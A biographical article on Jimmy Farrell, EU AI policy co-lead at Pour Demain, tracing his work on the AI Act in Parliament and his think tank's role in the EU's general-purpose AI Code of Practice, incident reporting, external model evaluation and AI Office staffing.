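# Jimmy Farrell: career and role as EU AI policy co-lead at Pour Demain

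## Education, consultancy and work on the AI Act in the European Parliament

Jimmy Farrell is EU AI policy co-lead at Pour Demain, a technology policy think tank, where he works on EU policy for general-purpose AI. He previously worked on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, on the staff of the internal market committee. He has also worked in public affairs consultancy and holds degrees in economics and public policy.

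### The AI Act and its terms

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists the Act's aims as making the single market work better, promoting human-centred AI, limiting risk and supporting innovation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designed the law in 2021 around the uses of AI. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk uses, and *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of a system that screens job applicants. A third tier has only transparency duties, and a spam filter has no specific duties. The Act applies in stages, with the bans applying since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August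 2025.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, fit badly into such a scheme because they have no single use. The legal definition, quoted in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), covers a model that has "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products, however its maker brings it to market. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

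Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), a model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it should be. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the category is flexible and uncertain, and that the Act writes this uncertainty into law instead of resolving it.

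The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) describes the office as its central point of expertise on AI. By Uuk's count, it had more than 125 staff in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover. Providers can show that they meet the rules by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 July 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

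### Economics, public policy and consultancy

Farrell holds a BSc in Economics and an MSc in Public Policy from Erasmus University Rotterdam. The source for this and nearly everything else about his early career is a one-paragraph biography, which appears on Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Jimmy Farrell* and on the page *Jimmy Farrell* on the OECD's AI policy site. Apart from his exact title, the two versions match almost word for word. Contributors and experts usually supply such texts themselves, so the second version does not independently confirm the first.

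According to the same paragraph, Farrell worked "closely with industry on digital and fintech policy areas" in public affairs consultancy within the EU. Fintech is financial technology, such as payment apps and online lending. Public affairs consultants follow bills for their clients, work out what a draft rule would mean for them, write position papers and arrange meetings with officials and members of parliament. The clients are often companies that a new rule would bind, so Farrell has some experience of EU rule-making from industry's side as well as from inside the Parliament.

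Neither page gives dates for his degrees or jobs, names the consultancy, or states his grade in Parliament, where he could have been a permanent official, a contract agent or a trainee. Neither states that he worked at the consultancy before Parliament, though the order of the sentences suggests it. There is no known interview in which Farrell explains why he moved into AI governance.

### The job of a committee secretariat

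Before joining Pour Demain, Farrell worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of IMCO, Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. The biography also covers this work in only one sentence and doesn't specify his tasks, though the secretariat's duties are known.

A committee secretariat is the permanent, non-partisan staff who support a parliamentary committee's work on legislation. *A Guide to the Work of EP Committees*, published by AALEP, an association of lobbyists, describes them as non-political career civil servants whose main role is to help the committee's chair organise its work. They also advise all members on procedure, help draft reports and assist in dealings with the Commission and with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The guide is undated but clearly old, since it describes members faxing in signed amendments, and its practical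 details may have changed. The European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020) gives a similar account, in which the secretariats organise meetings and planning and provide "support and advice on committee business". They share the work with other neutral services, including the lawyers of Parliament's Legal Service and the researchers of its policy departments.

Farrell worked in the committee's own secretariat, whose officials serve members of every party and have no political position to defend, so arguing for a policy on AI was not part of his job. Outsiders easily confuse these officials with the advisers whom each political group employs for each committee. Some of the paperwork is the same. The duties in the *Contract agent* notice for an IMCO adviser to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), one of Parliament's larger groups, included drafting and managing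 amendments, preparing voting lists and working closely with the group's lead member on the committee. But a group adviser also recommends what position to take.

### The AI Act's route through Parliament

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law, Parliament and the Council must both approve an identical text. Parliament's president first assigns a proposal to a lead committee. The AI Act had two lead committees, IMCO and LIBE (the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs). The Act's legal basis helps to explain why. Gstrein and colleagues note that the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, which is IMCO's area, but also on a treaty article about the protection of privacy. When two committees lead jointly, their secretariats share the work on the file.

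The committee's coordinators, one member for each political group, then decide which group gets the file. That group names a rapporteur, the member who will draft Parliament's position, and the other groups can appoint shadow rapporteurs to coordinate their own members. Under Parliament's rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2025), the rapporteur is responsible for the committee's report. The secretariat helps draft it.

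A legislative report consists largely of proposed changes to the Commission's text, with short justifications where useful. Members usually hold a first exchange of views before a draft exists, and the rapporteur presents the draft at a later meeting. According to AALEP, the secretariat must send the draft to the translators at least 12 working days before that meeting, with Friday counting as half a day. If it misses the deadline, members meet without a translation.

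After the presentation, the chair sets a deadline for amendments. Members must send theirs to the secretariat in two columns, with the Commission's text on the left, the proposed text on the right and every change in bold italics. Each amendment must apply to the original proposal, not to the rapporteur's changes. The chair decides whether each one is admissible, and the committee does not accept late amendments.

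On a contested bill, many of these amendments would change the same article in conflicting ways. The rapporteur therefore looks for wording that several groups can support and often proposes compromise amendments that take account of the different views, as L24 explains in a glossary of parliamentary terms. Finding such wording is the central political part of committee work for members. The secretariat has to make it fit the rest of the bill and ensure that the committee can vote on it in a sensible order.

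Members working on the AI Act also had to deal with general-purpose models, for which the Commission's proposal had no rules. Verfassungsblog described these models as "virtually unknown" when the Commission wrote it. Uuk disputes part of that account. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where he heads European policy, warned of the gap in August 2021 along with others, and the Slovenian government raised it that November while chairing the Council. Uuk has an interest in showing that his employer saw the problem early, but by his dates the issue was raised a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then the Council was settling a position that gave providers of general-purpose systems some obligations. Parliament settled its position later, while ChatGPT was in the news every week.

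In *Intelligence artificielle*, Wery (2023) reported on 11 May that Parliament had a compromise text and would hold its final vote in June. According to AALEP's guide, the stages of a report are normally about a month apart, but the report on the AI Act had taken just over two years from the Commission's proposal.

When a committee votes, the secretariat prepares the voting list, which gives the amendments in the order members will vote on them. The order matters because adopting one amendment can make another redundant. A quarter of the committee's members must be present, and they vote by show of hands unless a quarter of them ask for a roll call. Afterwards the secretariat drafts the minutes.

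The committee's text is only a recommendation to the full Parliament. At that stage, members can no longer table amendments alone. Only the committee responsible, a political group or at least 40 members can do so, according to TermCoord's *Terminology for Parliamentary Work* (2024). Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, with separate rules for what it called foundation models. Citing Kai Zenner, an adviser to the Christian Democrat member Axel Voss, Gstrein and colleagues explain that Parliament wanted duties along the whole chain from the maker of a model to its final user, so that developers would catch faults such as language bias early, whatever product the model ended up in.

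Parliament then negotiates with the Council in meetings called trilogues because the Commission also attends. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, the committee chair presides over it, and every political group that wants to take part has shadow rapporteurs on it. According to AALEP's guide, the team reports back to the committee after each stage, and the secretariat helps members deal with the other two institutions.

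General-purpose models were among the main reasons the AI Act's trilogues were difficult. Late in the negotiations, the German, French and Italian governments tried to keep foundation models out of the law altogether. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. The deal dropped the term "foundation model" and set basic duties for all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for those that carry systemic risk. Accounts differ on how much of this came from Parliament. Uuk describes Parliament's June position as already tiered, whereas a Verfassungsblog article described both Parliament's and the Council's versions as one set of rules for every such model and attributed the tiers to the final deal. Parliament had also wanted a strong, independent AI Office, but the final deal attached it to the Commission.

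The member states' ambassadors approved the compromise on 2 February 2024, which ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still block it. Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

IMCO has kept the file since then. It runs a working group with LIBE on how the Act works in practice, and the Irish member Michael McNamara co-chairs the group, according to IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*. When the Commission proposed to amend the Act, committees in Parliament disagreed over who should lead the work. MLex reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that IMCO and LIBE would lead it jointly. The two committees adopted their negotiating position on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm blog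 Inside Privacy.

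## The post at Pour Demain

By the end of October 2024, Farrell was working for Pour Demain on EU policy for general-purpose AI. In the committee secretariat he had served members of every party, whereas the staff of a think tank like Pour Demain try to persuade officials and politicians to adopt the rules it favours.

### A Swiss think tank with a Brussels arm

Pour Demain, French for "for tomorrow", works on policy for new technologies and began in Switzerland. Biographies of David Marti, who has led its AI work, provide the clearest evidence of how it has grown. The OECD's *David Marti* lists him as AI Programme Manager at "a Swiss think tank", where he develops recommendations "on a national and international level". RegHorizon's *David Marti* gives the same title and also describes the organisation as Swiss. Weblaw's *David Marti*, on a Swiss legal website, lists him as AI Policy Lead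 at "a European think tank". All three are undated, but Weblaw's is probably the latest because its list of his publications includes an article from July 2024.

The Swiss work on the same list includes a white paper on monitoring AI and an article in the newspaper NZZ arguing that Switzerland needed a clearer view of the technology, both written by Marti and Luca Schaufelberger in 2022. In 2023 Marti and three co-authors published a Pour Demain study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure. The July 2024 article is about the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and counts Switzerland as a member.

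Switzerland is outside the EU and has its own institutions, and Pour Demain seems to have divided its AI work accordingly. Marti's team covered Switzerland and international bodies, while Farrell's title and biography refer to the EU. Marti's title has no region in it and might have covered Farrell's work too, but their biographies don't show who reported to whom. Marti also came from a different background from Farrell, having studied physics, data science and technology policy and worked for the Swiss environment office and a renewable energy company.

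The Brussels arm is called Pour Demain Europe. The fullest description of how the organisation works is Pour Demain Europe's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* (2026), a job advertisement from August 2026 written to attract applicants. According to the advertisement, the AI team is spread across Brussels and Switzerland, the structure is flat, and 90% of operational decisions "stay with the person doing the work". The Swiss side is still active. The advertisement mentions contacts with the Swiss parliament and federal administration, and help in shaping the agenda of the Swiss AI Summit in 2027.

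The advertisement gives no budget or staff numbers, and neither it nor Farrell's and Marti's biographies name any funders. This is a gap for a group that tries to influence the regulation of AI companies, because readers cannot check whether any of its donors has a stake in the rules.

### Lead and co-lead

The earliest dated evidence of Farrell at Pour Demain is a guide to the Code of Practice that he put together with Afek Shamir, a fellow there. The version of 30 October 2024 gives his title as EU AI policy lead and lists his work address as the contact for questions (Farrell and Shamir, 2024), so he had joined by then. He may have joined some months earlier, because the October text updated a post that summarised an AI Office announcement of 30 July. His earliest possible start date is unknown, and he could have left Parliament before or after it passed the AI Act in March 2024.

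The version of the guide updated on 14 August 2025 lists Farrell as co-lead, as does his Tech Policy Press contributor page. His OECD page still lists him as "EU AI Policy Lead". Neither biography is dated. An archived copy would show only when someone saved the page, and the text could be much older.

The simplest explanation is that Farrell first led the EU work alone and began sharing the post some time between October 2024 and August 2025, in which case the OECD biography is out of date. Alternatively, Pour Demain may have used the two titles loosely, and little changed in practice. Neither of Farrell's biographies names the other co-lead. Marti led AI policy at Pour Demain, but none of Marti's biographies gives an EU-specific title, so they do not identify Marti as the co-lead.

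By 2026 Pour Demain also had the post of Director of AI Policy, which the August advertisement mentions several times without naming the holder. The post was going to Abra Ganz, the "incoming Director of AI Policy at Pour Demain" according to *Abra Ganz* from the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society. The page lists a talk by Ganz on 7 April 2026 about oversight of AI in the US Department of Defense. At the time Ganz ran the work on AI oversight at CARMA, the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment, and had advised policymakers in the US, the UK, South Korea and the EU. Tech Policy Press' undated *Abra Ganz* gives the title as Head of AI Policy, without "incoming". Ganz had probably started by the time the August advertisement appeared, though neither page gives a starting date.

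Farrell was therefore not the person about to become director in spring 2026. It is less clear whether he is still co-lead. The latest dated evidence for that title is the August 2025 guide, and neither he nor any EU lead appears in the advertisement. Ganz's appointment does not settle the question, since a director responsible for all of Pour Demain's AI policy could work alongside one or two EU leads.

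### What the work involves

According to his own biography, Farrell draws up proposals for how the EU can make sure that general-purpose AI is built and used responsibly. The 2026 advertisement gives more detail, but it is only a guide to his work because it describes an adviser's job and dates from almost two years after he first appears at Pour Demain. Someone leading the EU work would probably do much the same things and have more say over priorities.

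Pour Demain Europe advertised the job in two versions, one of which was a policy track. The policy adviser lives in Brussels and represents the organisation in meetings with the AI Office, the rest of the Commission, Parliament and other institutions. The adviser recommends how the EU should apply the AI Act and enforce the Code of Practice, and keeps in touch with other Brussels groups that work on AI safety. The adviser also writes responses to consultations, policy briefs and position papers. A policy brief is a short explanation of a problem with advice on how to address it, usually for busy officials, while a position paper sets out what the organisation wants and why.

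In a consultation, the Commission publishes questions or a draft, and anyone with an interest can send written comments by a deadline. This is the most open way to influence a rule, but the Commission received almost 430 submissions when it consulted on the Code of Practice in 2024, according to Farrell and Shamir. One response among hundreds is easy to overlook, which helps to explain why the advertisement emphasizes meetings and personal contacts so strongly.

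When the Commission invited outsiders to help draft the Code, it required civil society organisations applying on behalf of a particular group to have a presence in the EU. Academics and independent experts only had to show relevant expertise, so a Swiss think tank might have taken part another way, but Pour Demain's Brussels office made it easier to take part.

Advisers on the research track do not have to live in Brussels, but they travel there regularly to agree on positions with the policy team. They work on the technical questions behind the organisation's positions, such as AI standards, the reporting of serious incidents and ways to verify developers' claims. They also study glass-box evaluation, Pour Demain's term for testing by outside evaluators who have access to more of a model than its inputs and outputs. They must present their findings in a form that policymakers can use.

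Farrell's earlier career would have suited the policy track well. The advertisement describes direct experience of the AI Act as "a strong plus" and lists several years in EU public affairs as desirable. It also requires professional experience in AI safety or AI governance. Farrell's work on the AI Act in Parliament would count as governance experience, but his biography includes no technical work on AI. On the application form, candidates also name the thinkers on AI who have influenced them and the organisations, other than Pour Demain, that they would fund with $1 million for AI governance.

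Much of this resembles Farrell's earlier work in public affairs consultancy. But think tank staff work out their own positions, within whatever limits their funders set, instead of arguing for what a client wants. Farrell, who used to work alongside industry, now recommends rules for the part of it that builds general-purpose AI models.

### The OECD expert group on AI incidents

Farrell is also a member of the Expert Group on AI Incidents at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Incidents Experts* describes the group as an advisory body that helps member countries to "define, monitor and report AI incidents and hazards". The OECD says the group meets online every four to five weeks and lists four co-chairs. Irina Orssich heads the European Commission's AI policy sector, Marko Grobelnik is a researcher at the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and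 Elham Tabassi and Mark Latonero are from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The group therefore offers Farrell, who works on EU policy, regular contact with at least one senior Commission official.

The OECD loosely sorts its experts by type of stakeholder and lists Farrell under civil society. It lists Marti, who belongs to a different OECD group on AI risk and accountability, under business, although both men represent the same think tank.

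The group exists because governments know little about how often AI causes harm. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the cases that reach the media or academic journals are probably a small part of the total, though the recorded number has been rising exponentially. Records of what went wrong can show regulators which kinds of system are risky. But countries can compare their records only if they count the same things. If one country records near misses and another records only injuries, the first will look more dangerous even if its AI systems are safer.

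The OECD therefore started with definitions. A first paper, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, reviewed the terms already in use for AI and in other fields. The expert group discussed it at meetings in March, April and June 2023. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* followed in May 2024. Its draft definition of an incident, which the British trade association techUK summarised in *OECD incident report* (2024), covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are classed separately as hazards.

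The main result so far is a common format for reports, which the OECD published as *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Its 29 criteria for describing an incident are meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, spot new risks and assess the effects on people and the planet. Countries can use the same format and still decide for themselves how to respond to an incident. The framework does not oblige companies to report anything, so its effect depends on whether governments build it into their own rules.

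A shared format has to work for a wide range of cases. The OECD's blog post introducing the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with a woman caught in a scam involving a fake Brad Pitt. An incident like that has little in common with the large-scale risks that the AI Act's rules for the most capable models mainly address.

The group's work was linked to the AI Act early on. In June 2023, the Dutch organisation ALLAI announced that its president had joined the group. *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents* (2023) explained that the framework should align terms across countries before reporting schemes such as the one in the proposed AI Act took effect. The OECD was also building an AI Incidents Monitor to track real cases, partly to check whether the framework worked in practice. Pour Demain later worked on serious incident reporting in the Code of Practice,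 so Farrell's membership overlaps closely with his main job.

Farrell's contribution to the group's output is harder to determine. His OECD page does not show when he joined, and the group was already meeting in March 2023, well before the first dated evidence of him at Pour Demain. The foreword to the OECD's reporting framework credits the members collectively with discussing and reviewing drafts, but does not show whether Farrell was a member at the time.

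## Work on the Code of Practice and the AI Office

Farrell's best-documented work at Pour Demain concerns the Code of Practice. He co-wrote a guide to the Code for general readers and a paper on how outsiders should test AI models. Pour Demain also claims that it influenced the Code's text and helped the AI Office get more staff, but it doesn't mention Farrell in either claim.

### The guide and the paper

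The guide dates from the summer of 2024 and is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act run by the Future of Life Institute. In the version of 30 October 2024, Farrell and Shamir explain why the EU wanted a Code. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025, but they are written in general terms. Technical standards normally supply the detail, and the European standards bodies can take three years or more to agree on them. The Commission had not yet drafted its request for standards on general-purpose models. The Code would serve as guidance for providers in the meantime. A provider that did not follow it would have to prove compliance another way, which Farrell and Shamir thought could take more time and work.

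They also expected the eventual standards to build on the Code. Wording that got into the Code in 2025 could therefore still affect what companies do years later, which helps explain why a think tank would put so much effort into a voluntary document.

Most of the October guide covers who could take part in the drafting, the application deadlines, and the names and backgrounds of the experts in charge. It has little on the Code's content because no draft existed yet, and the authors don't argue for particular rules. They speculate that a permanent task force might review the Code after its adoption. They also say that their timeline of the drafting was out of date and that they couldn't share the new one for confidentiality reasons, which suggests that they had access to participants' documents.

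Farrell co-wrote the 14 August 2025 version of the guide with Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute. The Commission had published the final Code on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so this version could cover the finished document instead of a plan. In October 2024, Farrell and Shamir had expected the final text in April 2025.

Farrell's paper is more technical. He wrote it with Alejandro Tlaie, who signed it as an independent researcher. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside evaluators need to study the inside of a general-purpose model as well as its answers, and discusses how to arrange this securely. They released the paper in March 2025, while the Code was still in draft, and wanted the Code to endorse such testing.

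There are no known op-eds, talks or interviews by Farrell on these subjects. Tech Policy Press has a contributor page for him, which suggests he has written for the outlet, but the page lists no articles.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The Commission gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They were unpaid and could have no financial interest that might affect their independence. One group handled transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, whose remit included model evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce those risks. Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management, which covered serious incidents.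 Pour Demain's main interests were therefore covered by Samwald's and Schaake's groups.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to send written comments. A second draft followed in December. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March, with comments due by 30 March. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in their opening statement that feedback had led to substantial changes.

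Civil society organisations could try to influence the text by answering the Commission's consultation before the first draft, commenting in writing on each draft and speaking in the working groups. An organisation could join more than one working group but could send only one representative to each.

Companies that build general-purpose models had these opportunities too, and also met the chairs in separate workshops. The Commission justified the workshops by describing the companies as the Code's "main addressees", and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants. After the third draft, the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

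The chairs had to reconcile conflicting demands from model providers, other businesses and civil society. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gives copyright as a clear example. A request was more likely to succeed if several groups made it. In its 2026 job advertisement, Pour Demain Europe claims to have coordinated AI safety groups at key moments in the drafting, on both technical and political questions. It doesn't name the other groups or describe what they agreed to ask for.

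### Serious incident reporting

The advertisement also lists serious incident reporting among the parts of the Code that Pour Demain says it "shaped". As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Parliament and the Council adopted that duty before drafting of the Code began, so Pour Demain's claim can only concern the details, such as how quickly a company must report and what it must include.

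The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for these models, so the drafters had to set specific time limits. The third draft had a separate commitment on serious incident reporting, and the final Code sets deadlines according to severity. The shortest is two days, for incidents that affect critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. They must update their reports regularly and keep them for at least five years.

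The chairs could have taken some of these numbers for general-purpose models from the Act rather than from lobbying. For high-risk AI systems, the Act sets a limit of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

Pour Demain was working on incident reporting in time to influence the final text. Tlaie and Farrell's March 2025 paper links to a Pour Demain post on the subject, which also interests Farrell himself, a member of the OECD's expert group on AI incidents. But comparing the drafts could show only when the wording changed, not who persuaded the chairs to change it, because participants commented through a survey and the chairs combined their comments into a single text. Crediting Pour Demain with a particular line would require either a statement from one of the chairs, or Pour Demain's dated submission and some sign that other participants had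 not asked for the same thing, and the advertisement provides neither.

The deadlines also matter less if companies can dispute whether they have to report an incident. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the duty depends on the definition of a serious incident and that its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach in Australia. The institute thinks this uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed, and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

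### Glass-box evaluation

Pour Demain also claims credit for evaluators' access to models "beyond black-box testing". In a black-box test, the evaluator sends requests to a model and studies the answers. This can miss a dangerous ability that the model does not display during the test, or knowledge that the model still has after being trained to refuse questions about it. The paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists both among the problems that black-box testing cannot reliably detect. An evaluator who could examine the computations inside the model would have a better chance of finding them, but companies fear that such access would expose their trade secrets.

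Glass-box evaluation is meant to avoid this problem by letting evaluators look inside a model without taking a copy of it. In the same paper's proposed design, the model runs on secure hardware, and evaluators use a standard interface to measure its internal activity. They never see the raw parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and controls on outgoing data limit what they can take away.

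According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, a Pour Demain policy brief on the Code proposed combining black-box tests with "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators analyse a model's internals without holding the model. The brief also recommended "outside-the-box" checks, which draw on information about the model such as its documentation and training data. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy technology, has a stake in the proposal because the brief presented its work with the UK AI Safety Institute as one of the technical solutions.

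The first draft of the Code, published four months before Farrell's March 2025 paper, already required independent expert testing before the release of a model with systemic risk, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The paper was therefore not the reason external testing entered the Code. The European technology think tank interface also asked for outside assessment by default in its *Position Statement*, with an exemption only if a company had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, gave input on the Code as well and welcomed external evaluations in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

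Pour Demain's more distinctive request was for deep access to models, which the final Code grants in part. To help monitor models after release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. This does not apply if equally safe models are already available to evaluators. Companies also may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules on matters such as sensitive data and disclosure.

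A version without the usual restrictions can reveal abilities that don't show in the public product. But companies may provide it through an API, an online connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers, and an evaluator with only API access is still doing a black-box test. Farrell's former co-author was still working on this problem half a year after the Code came out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Pour Demain may have helped to get deeper access onto the agenda, but the Code left companies a lot of room to decide how much to give.

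### Industry's objections

Industry groups wanted a lighter Code. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the final text "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Google decided to sign and thought the final version improved on the early ones, but it warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

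A legal objection was that the drafters had gone beyond the Act. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the law. Pour Demain's position on evaluators was open to this criticism because the Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but does not expressly require them to let outsiders do it. Incident reporting was easier to defend because Article 55 requires it, so companies could object only to the details.

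The usual reply is that the Code explains how to meet existing duties without adding new ones, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes. A company that dislikes the Code can comply with the Act in another way. The drafters also cut some of the detail. For example, the final Code requires a copyright policy but leaves most of the policy's contents to the company.

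The Code is less optional than this reply suggests. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that didn't sign. But 27 companies had signed by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so most of the leading developers evidently thought signing was the better option.

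The Code also had defenders outside the AI safety groups. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed it as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). The London think tank Chatham House argued in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that other countries could learn from the Code even as many of them moved away from strict regulation.

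### Powers and staff for the AI Office

Pour Demain says it also shaped "enforcement provisions", but does not specify which ones. The main enforcement powers come from the Act, so the drafters of the Code could not have created them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. A company that refuses access or fails to answer a request for information risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

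These evaluations require officials with technical skills, and the AI Office started with few of them. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the office's staff at about 85 in December 2024, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. The UK's AI Safety Institute had more than 150 staff at the time, though it had no comparable law to enforce. Voss, who had been a shadow rapporteur for the Act, wanted more than 200 people in the office's two main AI Act units by the end of 2025.

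The office fell well short of that. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff in total and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It struggled to hire partly because advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading AI companies pay. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff also had to be EU citizens, which ruled out much of the world's AI talent. The office was still looking for a head of its safety unit.

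In 2026 a Polish member of Parliament asked whether the EU could cope with advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Uuk's lower figure of more than 125 for July 2026 matches the autumn 2025 count and is probably out of date.

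Pour Demain campaigned for more resources for the AI Office. Christoph, writing in May 2026, cites a recent report in which Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the compliance unit also works on the Act. The office may also need more people because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

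Pour Demain Europe also mentions a joint statement on the office's resources, with signatories from civil society and industry as well as individual experts. It claims that its research and advocacy contributed to a statement by Parliament making the same call, and to a hiring round for more than 40 posts at the AI Office. The hiring round seems to be real, as the news site Forkast (2026) reported about 40 openings with a deadline of 8 September 2026. Forkast put the resulting total at about 165, apparently by adding to the old figure of 125. Based on Virkkunen's figure, the total would be more than 180 if the office fills every post and nobody leaves.

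Pour Demain's part in the decision to hire is harder to establish. In 2024 Voss had called for a much larger office, and in 2025 Uuk was publicly criticising the slow hiring. The new enforcement powers gave the Commission its own reason to recruit, and the questions about Mythos added political pressure. Pour Demain's report may have helped by giving officials a specific number to argue for. Neither Christoph nor the advertisement identifies who wrote the report, so it is not known whether Farrell worked on it.
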